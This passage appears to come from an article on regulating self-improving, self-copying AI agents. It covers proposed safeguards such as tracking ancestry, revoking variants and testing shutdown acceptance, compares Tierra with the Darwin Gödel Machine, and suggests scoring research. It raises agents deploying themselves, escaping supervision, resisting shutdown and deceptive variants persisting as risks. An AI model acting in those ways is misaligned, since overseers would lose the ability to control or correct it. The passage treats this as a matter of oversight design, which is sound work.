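- access to the outside world through browsers, cloud computers, robots or other means.

Developers of high-impact agents would also have to record each system's ancestry, including changes to its prompts, memories and tools. An agent would not be allowed to acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Its developers would have to be able to identify and revoke every variant, run the agent in a restricted environment, log its riskiest actions independently, and test whether it still accepts shutdown in unfamiliar conditions.

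These records would help settle several of the disputes by showing which variants spread and whether deceptive ones persist. However, just counting how many of the five properties a system has could mislead. Tierra has the first four, but its programs could not leave their simulated computer. The Darwin Gödel Machine arguably has some form of all five, since its agents edit copies of themselves, inherit code, compete on benchmarks and can run commands. But humans choose its tests and can end the run. An assessment would also have to measure how strong each property is and check whether people can still interrupt the process.

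Rana and Singh's limits are mostly prohibitions and required safeguards, with no numerical values for the five properties. Researchers could develop such values by scoring artificial populations in closed environments, then checking whether higher scores predict which populations keep evolving after human selection stops. They would also need to test the scores on new kinds of systems, because a threshold based on Tierra might not work for language-model agents.
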